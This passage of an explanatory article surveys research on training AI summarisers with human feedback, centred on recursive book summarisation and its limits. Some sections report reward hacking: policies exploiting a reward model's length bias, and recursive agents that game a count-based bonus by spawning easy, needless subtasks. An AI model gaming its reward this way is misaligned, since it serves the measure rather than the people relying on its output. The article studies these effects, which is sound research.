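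The reward model did worse when the improvement made the summary shorter. It scored the better, shorter version higher only 62.6% of the time, while people chose it 76.4% of the time. There was no such gap for edits that added length. The rates for those were 89.2% for the reward model and 88.6% for people, though they come from a separate table whose figures differ slightly from those above.

Other tests gave mixed results. Changing "a guy" to "my ex" made one summary more accurate and raised its score by 0.69, equivalent to odds of two to one in favour of the edit. But the 6.7B model scored a post's title higher than the same title written twice only 58.4% of the time.

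The team also added "What should I do?" to summaries of posts from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice. The 1.3B model scored the summary with the added question higher about two-thirds of the time, and the 6.7B model did so about a quarter of the time. Most of the training posts came from relationship forums, where people often do ask for advice, so the smaller model may have learned to score summaries higher when they end with a request. That might also explain why the overtrained policy, which learned from another 1.3B reward model, wrote pleas for help.

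### How a small bias makes summaries longer

Suppose a reward model adds 0.02 to the score for every token. If two summaries are equally good but one has 24 tokens and the other 48, the longer one scores 0.48 higher, and the reward model predicts that labelers will choose it 62% of the time. This error is modest in a single comparison, but reinforcement learning repeats it across a million summaries, each time making longer ones a little more probable. Adding words is also much easier than finding better ones. With a KL penalty coefficient of 0.05, the log ratio would have to rise by almost 10 to cancel the extra 0.48.

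Some of the extra length is useful. When Stiennon and colleagues tested their 6.7B feedback model on news articles, labelers' ratings rose by 0.87 points on a 7-point scale for every extra 100 characters, presumably because longer summaries covered more. It is hard to separate that benefit from padding.

Stiennon's team corrected their results for length, which makes the comparison fairer, but the policy still writes long summaries. Wu and colleagues addressed the problem when collecting labels, by asking labelers to judge each summary against its own length budget. Length then had no significant effect on judged quality, and summaries did not often reach the maximum length. This seems the better remedy because it changes what the reward model learns, though it relies on labelers applying different standards to long and short summaries.

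A third option is to add a length correction to the training objective. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested this on DPO and similar methods, which also overoptimise. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fits these methods well when GPT-4's preferences are used in place of the gold score. The length correction did not prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse. A policy can still exploit features other than length.

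### Judging against a long source

All this concerns short texts, whereas a reward model for long documents must also compare a summary with a source of many thousands of words. Wu and colleagues found that reward modelling worked less well on book passages, typically about 600 tokens long, than it had on Reddit posts. They wished they had started with shorter passages.

In *LongRM*, Tang, Ji and colleagues (2025) built Long-RewardBench, a test with sources of up to 128,000 tokens. The tasks include question answering, summarisation, citation, code and mathematics. A judge must choose the better of two responses or rank several. The judges are generative reward models, which write a verdict with an explanation instead of producing only a score.

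In a first experiment on question answering and reasoning, most judges did well when the source was under 1,000 tokens, and one 70-billion-parameter model was almost always right on question answering. By 4,000 tokens, all four judges had fallen below 50%, the score expected from guessing. Llama-3.3-70B scored 0% on the reasoning task at 128,000 tokens. Guessing would have scored higher, so some of these failures probably weren't errors of judgment. Tang and colleagues report that with long inputs, judges often failed to answer in the required format or gave a verdict that contradicted their own explanation.

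They then trained smaller models to do better. To make training examples, they cut a long source down to the passages that mattered, had a strong model judge the responses against those, and put the rest of the source back. Further training favoured verdicts that matched their explanations. These are some of the results, as percentages:

| Judge | Summarisation, two responses | All tasks, ranking four responses | Overall average |
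|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.0 | 4.2 | 37.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 53.5 | 11.6 | 37.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.5 | 8.6 | 40.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 62.0 | 11.2 | 42.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.0 | 13.4 | 31.3 |
| Qwen3-8B after LongRM training | 68.0 | 17.6 | 43.9 |

The training clearly helped, but the summarisation scores are hard to interpret. Tang and colleagues used ROUGE-L scores to decide which summary was better, rather than asking people. A judge that scored 68% therefore agreed with ROUGE-L 68% of the time, and a judge that correctly disagreed with ROUGE-L would be marked wrong. The method of making training examples also suits questions that a few passages can answer. A summary's coverage depends on what matters in the whole source, so a model judging coverage may be able to safely cut little of the source.

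### Judging long outputs

*Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models on long responses, which averaged about 3,000 tokens. The five tasks are open-ended questions, answers based on retrieved documents, chat, writing and mathematical reasoning. In the first four, the model must pick the best of four responses, so guessing would score 25%; in reasoning, it chooses between two. Answering from retrieved documents is the task closest to summarisation. The table gives percentages for some of the models. A "classifier" is a reward model that outputs a single number, like Stiennon and colleagues'.

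| Model | Type | Overall | Retrieved documents | Writing | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B | Classifier | 74.9 | 57.3 | 78.6 | 78.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | Generative | 74.6 | 70.6 | 78.1 | 78.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Generative | 74.4 | 71.9 | 79.4 | 80.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | Classifier | 74.4 | 77.5 | 81.6 | 72.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Generative | 73.6 | 60.4 | 72.2 | 90.2 |
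| GPT-4o | Generative | 60.9 | 59.6 | 56.9 | 73.1 |

The classifiers did well for their size, and a 3-billion-parameter model ranked first overall. But the same model scored only 57.3% on retrieved documents, so a good average does not guarantee that a model judges summaries well. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

AI judges determined the correct choices in every task except reasoning, where the answers can be checked. GPT-4o scored each response against a list of criteria, and Gemini 2.5 Pro confirmed the winner. When GPT-4o picked the best of four responses directly, it agreed with those choices only 47% to 60% of the time, depending on the task. Its preferences evidently depended a good deal on how the researchers asked. The winning responses were also longer on average in every task. Huang and colleagues argue that long responses often contain more useful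 information, but a reward model biased towards length would also score higher as a result.

In a separate experiment that controlled for length, Huang and colleagues generated responses of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens and inserted a false statement or a harmful phrase for every 1,000 tokens. They made a matching copy with true or harmless statements in the same places, then checked whether a reward model scored the clean copy higher. GPT-4o became less accurate as responses got longer, and it missed more errors in the middle than at the beginning or end. An 8-billion-parameter Skywork classifier lost less accuracy with length, but it detected errors near the end more reliably than earlier ones. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is because the two texts in a training pair start with the same instruction and differ only later. If a policy were trained to write long summaries using such a classifier's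 scores, a false statement in the opening paragraphs would probably reduce its reward less than the same statement at the end.

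## Splitting a book into parts that people can judge

Labelers and reward models both work better with short texts than with long ones. Wu and colleagues therefore split the job of summarising a novel into a few hundred short tasks. They used GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that could process only 2,048 tokens (roughly 1,500 words) at a time, including the summary it was writing.

### The procedure

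1. A simple program cuts the book into passages of about 600 tokens, at chapter or paragraph breaks where it can.
2. The model summarises each passage in at most 128 tokens. These are the *leaf tasks*.
3. The program joins 10 to 13 neighbouring summaries into one text, and the model summarises that text in at most 192 tokens. This is a *composition task*.
4. The program joins up to eight of the new summaries, and the model summarises those in at most 384 tokens. This step repeats until one summary is left.

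An average book has about 200 leaf tasks and 20 composition tasks directly above them. The 20 summaries these produce typically go into three further composition tasks, and a last one joins the three results. That makes about 224 tasks in total, about nine in ten of them leaves. Each step is meant to make the text 5 to 10 times shorter, though the last step usually shortens it less because it joins so few summaries.

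A passage from the middle of a novel may make little sense on its own, so the model also receives its earlier summaries from the same level, in order. The program drops the oldest summaries when space runs out. The team also tried including the original text of earlier pages, but the results were worse because so little of it fitted.

A 600-token passage and a 128-token summary leave about 1,300 tokens free in the model's context, enough for around 13 earlier summaries of 100 tokens each. At the leaves, the model therefore has an outline of only roughly the previous 8,000 tokens of the book.

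### One event, from its page to the final summary

Take an invented novel of 120,000 tokens, cut into 200 passages. In passage 107, Ines finds a letter behind the kitchen clock. Her brother Tomas admits in it that he burned down the family mill, and she puts the letter in the stove before her sister Ruth comes in. The event might travel up the tree like this:

| Task | Text to summarise | What the summary keeps |
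|---|---|---|
| Leaf | Passage 107 | Ines finds a letter in which Tomas admits burning down the mill. She burns it before Ruth comes in. |
| First composition | Summaries of passages 101 to 110 | Ines learns that Tomas burned down the mill and destroys the proof. |
| Second composition | Seven summaries, covering passages 71 to 140 | Ines protects Tomas, who burned down the mill. |
| Final composition | Three summaries, covering the whole book | Ines hides her brother's crime until Ruth discovers it and leaves. |

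The first round of summarising drops the clock and the second drops the letter, as they should. But the crime has to be kept through four summaries, and the model writes the first without having seen the end of the book. If the fire happened in passage 20, the model has no account of it when it summarises passage 107, so the letter is its only evidence that the mill matters. Seeing so little of the book can also lead the model to misread a passage, as when it turned a request for a dance in *Pride and Prejudice* into a proposal of marriage.

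### Training one model for every level

Every task in the tree consists of some earlier summaries, a text, and a prompt to summarise it, so a single model can do them all. The team first tried separate models for the leaves and for the composition tasks above them, but one shared model worked better.

Training went from demonstrations to comparisons to reinforcement learning, as it had when Stiennon and colleagues worked on Reddit posts. Here, though, labelers wrote the demonstrations, and they judged each summary only against the text the model had been given. Most runs used a KL penalty coefficient of 0.02 and 150,000 episodes, where an episode is one attempt at a task.

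Composition tasks make this harder because the text to be summarised comes from the model. To prepare one for a labeler, the team had to run its best model on everything below it, since paying people to write the lower summaries would have cost too much. Early in training those summaries were poor, and labelers agreed with one another less when the text was incoherent. Every improvement to the model also changed its leaf summaries, so the composition tasks no longer resembled the ones it had trained on. Wu and colleagues call this auto-induced distributional shift. They did not measure it, but they generally found that more training on the leaves alone also improved ratings one level up.

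The team began at the bottom of the tree, training only on summaries of the opening 10 to 13 passages of each book. Labelers usually worked through these in one sitting, so they knew a little more about the story than the model did. Once these leaf summaries looked reasonable, the team added the composition task directly above them. Together these tasks form the *first subtree*, which covers only about 6% of an average book. Finally, the team trained on the whole tree, choosing a level at random and then a task from that level. This gave the few tasks near the top far more weight than choosing uniformly from all tasks would have. The team had no fixed rule for moving to the next stage and did so when the summaries seemed good enough.

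### A separate reward for each task

During reinforcement learning, each task is its own episode, and no reward passes from one task to another. The summary of passage 107 earns a score only for how well it summarises that passage, and the score does not change if the final summary later suffers because the letter is missing.

The alternative is to rate only the final summary and give every task in the tree the same reward. That rating would reflect what readers care about, but it would not show which of 224 summaries caused a problem.

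A recent experiment compared the two kinds of reward directly. Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Agent Optimization*, trained agents that split up a task and hand the pieces to copies of themselves. Each copy's reward is

R = success at its own task + λ × (success rate of the tasks it handed out)

Setting λ = 0 gives Wu and colleagues' arrangement, except that a measure of success replaces the reward model's score. The test was a crafting game in which making one item requires making others first. When each level of the tree had equal weight, agents rewarded for their own tasks succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 79% when every copy received the reward for the overall result. Without that weighting, the rates fell to 75% and 61%.

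This supports local rewards, but the conditions are favourable because a program can check whether an agent has crafted a plank, and the recipe guarantees that the plank is needed. A leaf summary, however, can describe its passage well and still omit details that become important in the rest of the book.

In the same project, a local reward went wrong when the bonus depended on the number of successful subtasks instead of the success rate. Agents handed out more and more easy, unnecessary subtasks. Training slowed down, and success at the main task collapsed after about 40 steps.

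Scoring each task separately also doesn't show whether it was the right task to set. Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents*, address this by having the agent write a rubric, a short list of weighted success criteria, before it hands out a subtask. The agent cannot change the rubric afterwards, and the subtask's reward is the weighted total of its marks on those criteria. Rubrics from an untrained model helped little, so the team trained the model to write rubrics that ranked attempts known to have succeeded above those known to have failed. They also gave a further reward to subtasks that accounted for a large share of a successful solution. On two sets of text-based games, the full method beat strong recursive agents by an average of 5 and 13 percentage points.

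In Wu and colleagues' tree, by contrast, the leaf tasks get no instructions from above. A small test suggests that this matters. The team checked whether the final summaries answered 100 questions about books and film scripts. Ordinary summaries contained correct answers to 10. When the team repeated the question at every step of the tree, the final texts contained correct answers to 29. The model could evidently find more of the relevant details when it was given the question, but a general summary has no single question to answer.

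*MaxIM* (Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2026) rewards each step for how useful it is later. The model reads a text piece by piece and keeps one running summary of limited length. In one test, the text is a scientific paper, and the summary has to help another model answer questions at the end. During training, a separate model called the critic estimates how probable the correct answers are with the running summary and without it. The reward is the logarithm of the first probability divided by the second, so a summary that raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.6 earns log 3, or about 1.1. A model could also earn this reward by inventing text that happens to point to the answer, so another reward favours summaries that stay closely tied to what the model has just read.

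Jeong and colleagues also show mathematically why compressing well at each step isn't enough. A detail that the running summary drops is lost unless the text mentions it again, and these losses add up. Their training therefore credits each step with later rewards too, and gradually shifts the emphasis to performance on the final task. Without human preference labels, they report better results than ordinary reinforcement learning, imitation or prompting. But someone has to decide in advance which questions matter, and for a summary of a novel, that is much of what the labelers were there to judge.

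### What splitting the book gains

The most obvious gain is that labels take less work to collect. People read the same amount for each task however long the book is, and one book supplies a couple of hundred different tasks, whereas rating the whole would supply only one.

Errors also become easier to trace. Suppose the final summary of the invented novel said that Ruth burned down the mill. A reader could check the three summaries below it, then the seven below the one that mentions the fire, then the ten leaf summaries below that, and finally the passage in the novel. That means reading about 20 short summaries and a page or two of the novel. Wu and colleagues say this kind of tracing works for relatively isolated facts. It would help much less with a complaint about theme or emphasis, which may have no single source.

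The procedure also has no upper limit on length, because each extra level lets the tree cover a text up to eight times as long without making the tasks larger. The model produced plausible summaries of books with hundreds of thousands of words, though it could process at most about 1,500 words at a time.

### The test on 40 new books

For the final test, the team took the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, a book-review site. GPT-3's training data was older than these books, so the model could not have memorised them. Two labelers read each book, summarised it, and then rated each other's summaries and the models' from 1 to 7. They agreed nearly 80% of the time on which of two model summaries was better.

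The team tested models with 6 billion and 175 billion parameters, and had each model summarise every book three times. They varied the summaries by moving the points where the program cut the text, and this alone changed the results considerably. The position of the cuts therefore partly determines which details reach the top of the tree.

Labelers gave a 6 to just over 5% of the best model's summaries, or about six of the 120 (three for each of 40 books), and a 5 to just over 15%. The model's average rating was well below the average for summaries by people, which was about 6 according to OpenAI.

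Feedback training clearly helped the large model, and helped the small one less. For Ann Napolitano's novel *Dear Edward*, about a boy who is the only survivor of a plane crash, the best human summary scored 6.7 overall and one from the feedback-trained model scored 6.0. A summary from the imitation-trained model scored 1.0 because it kept repeating a single sentence about the boy's fame. The team picked this book to illustrate a rating of 6, so the gap is not typical. For *In an Instant*, which the team picked to illustrate a rating of 2, the imitation-trained model's summary scored 2.5, slightly higher than the feedback-trained model's.

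Models trained only on the first subtree did about as well as those trained on the whole tree, and the last round of full-tree training made the large model worse. The first result is encouraging for anyone who wants to collect fewer labels, because the model could apply what it learned from the opening pages of books to the rest.

Six of the 40 books were non-fiction, and their summaries ranked 1st, 2nd, 4th, 5th, 7th and 11th by average rating. Reports may therefore be easier to summarise than novels, perhaps because their authors state the main points. But the model may also have already known something about the subjects, since it used outside knowledge for other books. Its summary of a prequel to *The Hunger Games* mentioned characters who appear only in the original trilogy. When the team gave it a *Harry Potter* book with many of the names changed, it still rendered "you-know-who"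 as Voldemort.

Prior knowledge is a bigger problem for the older books in public test sets. On BookSum, a collection of books with published summaries, the large model trained on the first subtree reached a ROUGE-1 score of 43.2, compared with 39.5 for the best earlier model that wrote its own sentences. The team could not rule out that GPT-3 had seen some of this material in training. On NarrativeQA, a set of questions about books and film scripts, a separate model answered from the summaries alone. Its ROUGE-L score was 18.5 with the final summary and 21.0 with the longer summaries one level below, so the last step removed some useful detail. An earlier system that searched the full texts scored 32.0, and OpenAI corrected its announcement after learning of better earlier results. GPT-3 did extremely well on the same questions without any summary, presumably from memory.

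### Comparisons against demonstrations, per hour of work

The Reddit experiment did not separate the benefit of comparisons from the benefit of better data. Wu and colleagues could separate the two because the same trained labelers produced both their demonstrations and their comparisons. Their test used the 6B model and only the opening passages of books.

They trained imitation models on about 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 demonstrations. They then took the two smaller ones, collected about as many comparisons as each had demonstrations, and ran one round of reinforcement learning. Including reading time, a demonstration took about 6.5 minutes and a comparison about 1.8. At those rates, the labeling hours work out as follows:

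| Imitation only | Hours | Imitation, then comparisons | Hours | Better summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 demonstrations | 1,080 | 5,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons | 690 | About equal |
| 20,000 demonstrations | 2,170 | 10,000 demonstrations and 10,000 comparisons | 1,380 | With comparisons |

For the same number of labels, comparisons were about as useful as extra demonstrations at first and clearly more useful later. Per hour of work, they were more useful at both stages. This is surprising because a comparison gives the model at most a single yes or no, while a demonstration shows it a whole summary. The likely reason is that comparisons are about the model's current output, whereas after ten thousand demonstrations, another one mostly shows the model things it can already do.

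The result does not show that demonstrations are unnecessary, since every run began with thousands of them. It also comes from one model size and only from leaf tasks, and the hours do not include the considerable computation that reinforcement learning requires.

### Where the method came from

OpenAI's larger aim was *scalable oversight*, finding ways for people to supervise AI on tasks that are too long or difficult for them to check unaided. Wu and colleagues drew on two proposals from 2018. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei proposed *iterated amplification*. A person breaks a hard question into easier ones, copies of the current model answer those, and the person combines the answers. The model then learns to give the combined answer directly, which makes its copies better helpers in the next round. They tested this on five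 artificial problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network, with a hand-written program in place of the person. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* describes *recursive reward modelling*, in which the helpers assist the person in judging another model's work. Its example is a model that writes a fantasy novel. The judge has no time to read the novel, so other models, trained earlier on simpler tasks, summarise the plot and check the grammar and character development.

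Wu and colleagues' lower summaries play the same role for a labeler judging a higher one. Their method is simpler because a fixed rule divides the book and training begins with the lowest summaries. They also never trained a model to summarise a book in one go, as amplification would eventually require. Two warnings in the recursive reward modelling proposal apply to their tree of summaries. If the helpers overlook some aspect of the work, training may push that aspect in any direction, and it was an open question whether the helpers' mistakes would build up from one level to the next.

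### Later versions

As language models improved, researchers kept the tree of summaries but stopped training models to produce it. In *BooookScore*, Chang, Goyal and colleagues (2023) prompted GPT-4 to summarise each part of a book and then merge the summaries, a method now known as *hierarchical merging*. They compared it with *incremental updating*, in which the model reads the parts in order and keeps revising one running summary. On 100 recent books, annotators marked 353 confusing spots in the merged summaries and 840 in the incremental ones. However, the incremental summaries had more detail, and some annotators preferred them for that reason. The annotators had not read the books, so these counts measure coherence and not faithfulness.

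Merging is still a standard method. *BookAsSumQA* (2025) uses it with pieces of about 2,000 tokens. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* uses pieces of about 8,000 tokens, from novels and court documents that average well over 100,000. It found that repeated merging can amplify invented facts, and got better results by passing extracts from the source up the tree along with the summaries.

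Other researchers let the model decide where to cut. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) store the text outside the model, which writes small programs to inspect it, split it and run the model on the pieces. This works on inputs more than ten times as long as the model could otherwise take in. Gandhi and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model to work similarly on transcripts of *Dungeons & Dragons* games, with GPT-5-mini judging the subtasks. On questions that required gathering information from 55,000 to 175,000 tokens of transcript, their model scored 0.32 out of 1, compared with 0.20 for a model trained to work alone. In nearly all its successful attempts, it made a single round of cuts, gave each piece to one copy of itself and combined the answers, whereas GPT-3 had needed three layers of merging to cover a novel.

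## Whether good judgments at each step yield a good summary of the whole

Wu and colleagues told their labelers to judge each summary only against the text the model had received for that task. In a composition task, that text consists of the model's own earlier summaries, so a labeler could approve the final summary of a novel without having read the novel.

In an appendix, the team describes an arrangement it would have preferred. The labeler would judge how well each summary represented the whole section of the book it covered. The lower-level summaries would help with this, and when they were confusing or contradicted each other, the labeler could check the original text. The reward for the final summary would then reflect how well it summarised the book. The team thought this might have reduced the errors that build up from level to level, and that it would work especially well if the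 model could also answer questions about the text.

They did not build this version because GPT-3 could process so little text at a time, and because it would have complicated their software and made the labelers' task somewhat harder. These were good reasons in 2021. But they meant that training never used a judgment of global quality, meaning how well the final summary serves a reader as an account of the whole book. To expect good book summaries from such training, one has to believe something like this:

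1. Labelers judge each summary correctly against its input.
2. The input to each task still contains everything the final summary will need.
3. Small errors do not build up from one level to the next.
4. If every step is good, the whole is good.

Wu and colleagues do not present the argument in this form, and they doubted parts of it. They warn that splitting up the task "could be fundamentally limiting" and give three kinds of example.

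### Three hard cases

In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the main character for her hand. This is an invitation to dance, which is clear from the whole chapter but not from the passage alone. The model summarised it as a marriage proposal.

One level up, the labeler has only the leaf summaries, which report a proposal. Summary A mentions the proposal, and summary B says that he asked her to dance. The labeler should choose A, because B contradicts the leaf summaries. A summary that left the event out would have poor coverage, since a proposal matters to the story. Reinforcement learning then makes the model more likely to repeat what is in its input, including the error. Both labelers have done their job properly, because the one at the leaf took the phrase in its usual sense, so the first premise holds even though the summary is false.

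The error may even be more likely to reach the final summary than the truth would have been. The next round of summarising would probably drop an invitation to dance because it is a small event, whereas every round should keep a proposal. Compression may therefore favour mistakes that make an event seem more important than it was.

As a partial safeguard, the guidelines asked for summaries to mark a reader's uncertainty in square brackets. Writing "asks for her hand [maybe in marriage]" would have warned everyone working on the higher-level summaries, but the safeguard works only if someone notices the ambiguity.

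A newer method seems open to the same problem. Jeong and colleagues reward each new version of a running summary for staying closely tied to the model's current input, to discourage the model from making things up. That input includes the previous version, so the reward could also encourage the model to keep an error from that version.

Wu and colleagues also worried about details whose importance emerges only later, as in a mystery. In the invented novel about the burned mill, Ines finds her brother's confession behind the kitchen clock, and the leaf summary sensibly leaves out the clock. If Ruth remembers in the last chapter that only their mother ever touched that clock, an attentive reader will realise that the mother hid the confession, and so knew about the fire all along. The model has no earlier mention of the clock to connect with this memory, so the final summary misses the twist.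 The labeler who judged the summary of passage 107 followed the guidelines, which penalise small details, and could not have known without reading the ending that the clock would matter.

If Ruth explained her reasoning aloud, the last passage would contain the whole twist, and the tree would have a good chance of keeping it. Detectives in mystery novels often give such explanations, and reports usually state their conclusions. The second premise is therefore more likely to hold for texts that spell out what matters than for those that leave the reader to work it out.

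The remaining case is a theme, such as growing love or resentment, that builds up through many details that are each too minor for a chapter summary. Suppose 40 of the 200 passages in the invented novel each contain a slight between Ines and Ruth, and each slight has a 5% chance of appearing in its passage's leaf summary. On average, two of the 40 reach the next level, where they look like trivia. A reader of the book would call resentment a main theme because it keeps recurring, but the first round of summarising has removed nearly all the evidence that it does. More careful labelers would not help, because each omission was correct by itself.

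### Correct parts and a wrong whole

*When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) discusses the task of finding the second smallest number in a long list. Suppose one worker gets 3, 9 and 12, and another gets 4, 5 and 20. If each reports the second smallest number in its own part, the answers are 9 and 5. Both are right, but the second smallest number overall is 4, which nobody can work out from 9 and 5. If each worker reports its two smallest numbers instead, the overall answer can be found from their reports.

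The solution is to change the question asked about each part, since better answers to the original question would not have helped. It is easy to see what to ask about a list of numbers, but nobody can say in advance which details in passage 107 of a novel will matter later in the book.

Xu and colleagues express the final score as a fraction of the ideal score, and split that fraction into three factors:

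final score / ideal score = ρ(task) × ρ(merging) × ρ(model)

Here ρ(task) is the share that remains if the model summarises and merges the parts as well as the format allows. The factor ρ(merging) is the share of this that the actual merging step achieves when given ideal summaries of the parts, and ρ(model) is the share of that result that remains when the model's actual summaries replace the ideal ones. With invented values of 0.7, 0.9 and 0.9, the product is about 0.57. Perfect summaries and perfect merging would raise it only to 0.7. Judging each step can improve ρ(merging) and ρ(model), but not ρ(task), because that loss remains even when labelers have nothing to correct in any step.

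Researchers cannot measure these factors directly, but some tasks clearly suffer more from splitting than others. In one of the team's tests, a model had to identify a character whose name was masked in a long dialogue script, using clues scattered throughout. Splitting worked badly unless the merging step got back nearly all of the script. Letting neighbouring pieces overlap by 1,000 tokens made little difference across the team's tasks. A summary of a novel has to include main events, which a single passage may contain, and explain motives and relationships, which are often spread across the book.

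### How losses add up

Even when every important detail appears plainly in some passage, it has to get through several rounds of summarising. A typical book in Wu and colleagues' tree needs four. If each round keeps a given detail with probability 0.8, the chance that it reaches the final summary is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41

Of 20 such details, about eight would survive. The result is very sensitive to the rate at each step:

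| Chance of keeping a detail at each step | Chance that it reaches the final summary |
|---|---|
| 80% | 41% |
| 90% | 66% |
| 95% | 81% |
| 99% | 96% |

A short summary that keeps 80% of the important details in its input might well earn a good rating. But if each of four levels of summarising kept only 80%, labelers could be satisfied at every level while the final summary lost more than half the important details. To keep 80% of them in the final summary, each level would have to keep about 95%.

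The calculation is too simple because it assumes that all details are equally likely to survive and that the rounds are independent. Suppose instead that half the details are obvious and have a 99% chance of surviving each round, while the other half are subtle and have a 61% chance. The first round still keeps 80% of the details on average, but now 55% reach the final summary, including 96% of the obvious ones and 14% of the subtle ones. The simple version therefore probably exaggerates the total loss, and it doesn't show how much more of the subtle detail is lost. Repetition also helps, because an event that comes up in several chapters has several chances to reach the final summary.

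The number of rewrites matters too. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmentation as Synthesis* (2026), a paper on merging passages found by a search, notes that every merge risks losing or inventing information. Merging 200 pieces in sequence can mean rewriting the earliest 199 times, whereas merging them in pairs, as a tree, rewrites each at most eight times. If a detail had a 95% chance of surviving each rewrite, it would have a 66% chance of surviving eight and practically none of surviving 199.

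The formula favours Wu and colleagues' tree, but it does not describe real models closely. When Chang and colleagues compared merging summaries with updating a single running summary of each book, the running summaries had more detail, even though they were rewritten more times. The model probably tends to copy a detail once it is in the running summary.

If one rewrite drops a detail, it stays lost unless the text repeats it, as Jeong and colleagues showed for running summaries. *ConCise* (2026) uses the data processing inequality to make the same argument for systems that answer a question by searching in several rounds. This theorem shows that losses are permanent, though not that they are large. The system in *ConCise* avoids them by adding each round's conclusion to a list and never rewriting the earlier ones, but the list keeps growing. For a novel with 200 leaf summaries of 100 tokens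 each, the list would be 20,000 tokens long and would still need to be summarised.

### What happened when Wu and colleagues trained on the tree

Models trained only on the first subtree summarised whole books about as well as those trained on every level, which is the best evidence that judgments at each step are enough. On BookSum, the large first-subtree model got a higher ROUGE-1 score than the large full-tree model, 43.2 against 41.5. The training evidently carried over to levels of the tree for which the model had no labels.

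But the summaries of whole books got significantly lower ratings than summaries from any of the individual tasks in the tree. Wu and colleagues found this unsurprising, because the final summary reflects the errors made at every level. The lower ratings are as expected from the arithmetic, and they count against the third premise.

The comparison is imperfect, however, because the people who rated the final summaries had read the books and could notice errors that no step labeler could have detected. They had also written summaries of the same books, which may have raised their standards. A better test would have two groups rate the same final summaries, one given only the summaries from the level below and the other given the whole book. The gap between their ratings would show how much step judgments miss.

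The failure of full-tree training is harder to interpret. If judgments near the top of the tree contained much information about the quality of the whole, adding them should have helped. Instead, the last large model trained on the full tree was noticeably worse than the one before it. The team suggested several possible reasons:

- They had hardly tuned the training settings of the large models, because each run cost so much computation.
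- Summaries got worse towards the top of the tree, so the composition tasks there had poor inputs. Since labelers agreed less about incoherent inputs, their comparisons were noisier.
- Only about a third of the tasks in reinforcement learning were leaf tasks, although leaves make up about nine-tenths of a real tree.

The problem with poor inputs matters most for the argument because it makes the first premise depend on the third. Errors at the bottom of the tree spread upwards into the final summary. They also make the labels less reliable at the levels where someone might have corrected those errors, because nobody can reliably say which of two summaries better reflects a garbled text.

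A trade-off between levels in the mix of tasks probably does not explain the decline. The best full-tree model did worse than the best first-subtree model at the lower levels, better at the higher ones, and about equally well on whole books, but the later, disappointing model was worse at every level. The team also suspected the imitation-trained model or the reward model, but neither had become significantly worse at the lower levels, so they thought the problem was mainly in the reinforcement learning itself. They said they had no good hypothesis for the decline and could not rule out a bug in the code or chance differences between runs.

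The failure of full-tree training is weak evidence against step judgments, because it may have had ordinary engineering causes. The lower ratings for whole books are stronger evidence, even though the raters differed.

### Returning source passages to the merging step

Later researchers tried to fix the tree method by letting the model consult the source while it merges summaries. This resembles what Wu and colleagues had wanted for their labelers. In *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, Ou and Lapata had Llama 3.1 summarise long texts in pieces of 8,000 tokens. For each piece, the system also selected source text in one of three ways. A separate model extracted the most important sentences, a search tool retrieved passages that matched the summary, or Llama cited the passages it had used. During merging, the selected text either accompanied the summaries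 or replaced them.

They tested this on 151 US court cases, averaging 156,000 tokens of documents each, and on 194 recent novels, averaging 133,000 tokens. The table gives results for the novels with the 70-billion-parameter model. The first score measures how well the facts in a summary match those in an expert's summary. The second is an automatic estimate of how well the source supports the summary. Both run from 0 to 100.

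| Method | Match with expert's facts | Support in the source |
|---|---|---|
| One pass over the text, cut to fit | 35.2 | 57.9 |
| Ordinary merging | 42.2 | 57.8 |
| Summaries plus extracted sentences | 45.6 | 58.5 |
| Summaries plus retrieved passages | 44.3 | 59.3 |
| Extracted sentences only | 23.5 | 59.7 |
| Retrieved passages only | 25.4 | 66.7 |
| Cited passages only | 21.8 | 78.4 |

Adding source text to the intermediate summaries helped a little. Replacing them with source text made the final summaries much less like the expert's, even though the source seemed to support them better. Ou and Lapata read these final summaries and found that many dwelt on casual dialogue and scene descriptions. With the smaller Llama model, raising the limit on merged text from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens improved the match for retrieved passages only from 23.3 to 27.9, compared with 38.4 when the intermediate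 summaries were included too. The intermediate summaries evidently helped by selecting what mattered.

Ou and Lapata also checked the claims in summaries of one novel by hand. The book fully supported 72.7% of the claims when extracted sentences accompanied the summaries being merged, compared with 59.1% for ordinary merging and 48.8% when extracted sentences replaced those summaries. If the first two final summaries had 22 claims each, which would fit the percentages, the first had three more fully supported claims than the second. This difference is in the same direction as the match scores, but one book is not enough to tell how large the benefit usually is.

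This method would probably correct the misunderstanding of the dance. A piece of 8,000 tokens is long enough to include the surrounding scene, and a merging model that can see the original text has a chance to correct a bad summary. The method would not reliably keep the kitchen clock in the summary. At each level, the system chooses only from the passages it kept at the level below, so it cannot recover a sentence it left out in the first round. It makes that first selection without access to the ending, as with the first summary. Most of the forty small slights would be lost for similar reasons.

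### Reading everything at once

Models that can take in a whole book make merging unnecessary. In *Scaling Multi-Document Event Summarization*, Pratapa and Mitamura (2025) compared four methods on collections of roughly 100 documents, mostly news articles, using models that could process 128,000 tokens. The methods were reading everything at once, merging summaries in a tree, updating one running summary, and retrieving the most relevant documents and summarising only those. For 62 of the collections, Pratapa compared the four summaries with a reference, without knowing which method had produced each one, and picked the best and the worst, with ties allowed.

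| Method | Times rated best | Times rated worst |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieving documents first | 45 | 4 |
| Reading the full text | 28 | 10 |
| Updating a running summary | 18 | 21 |
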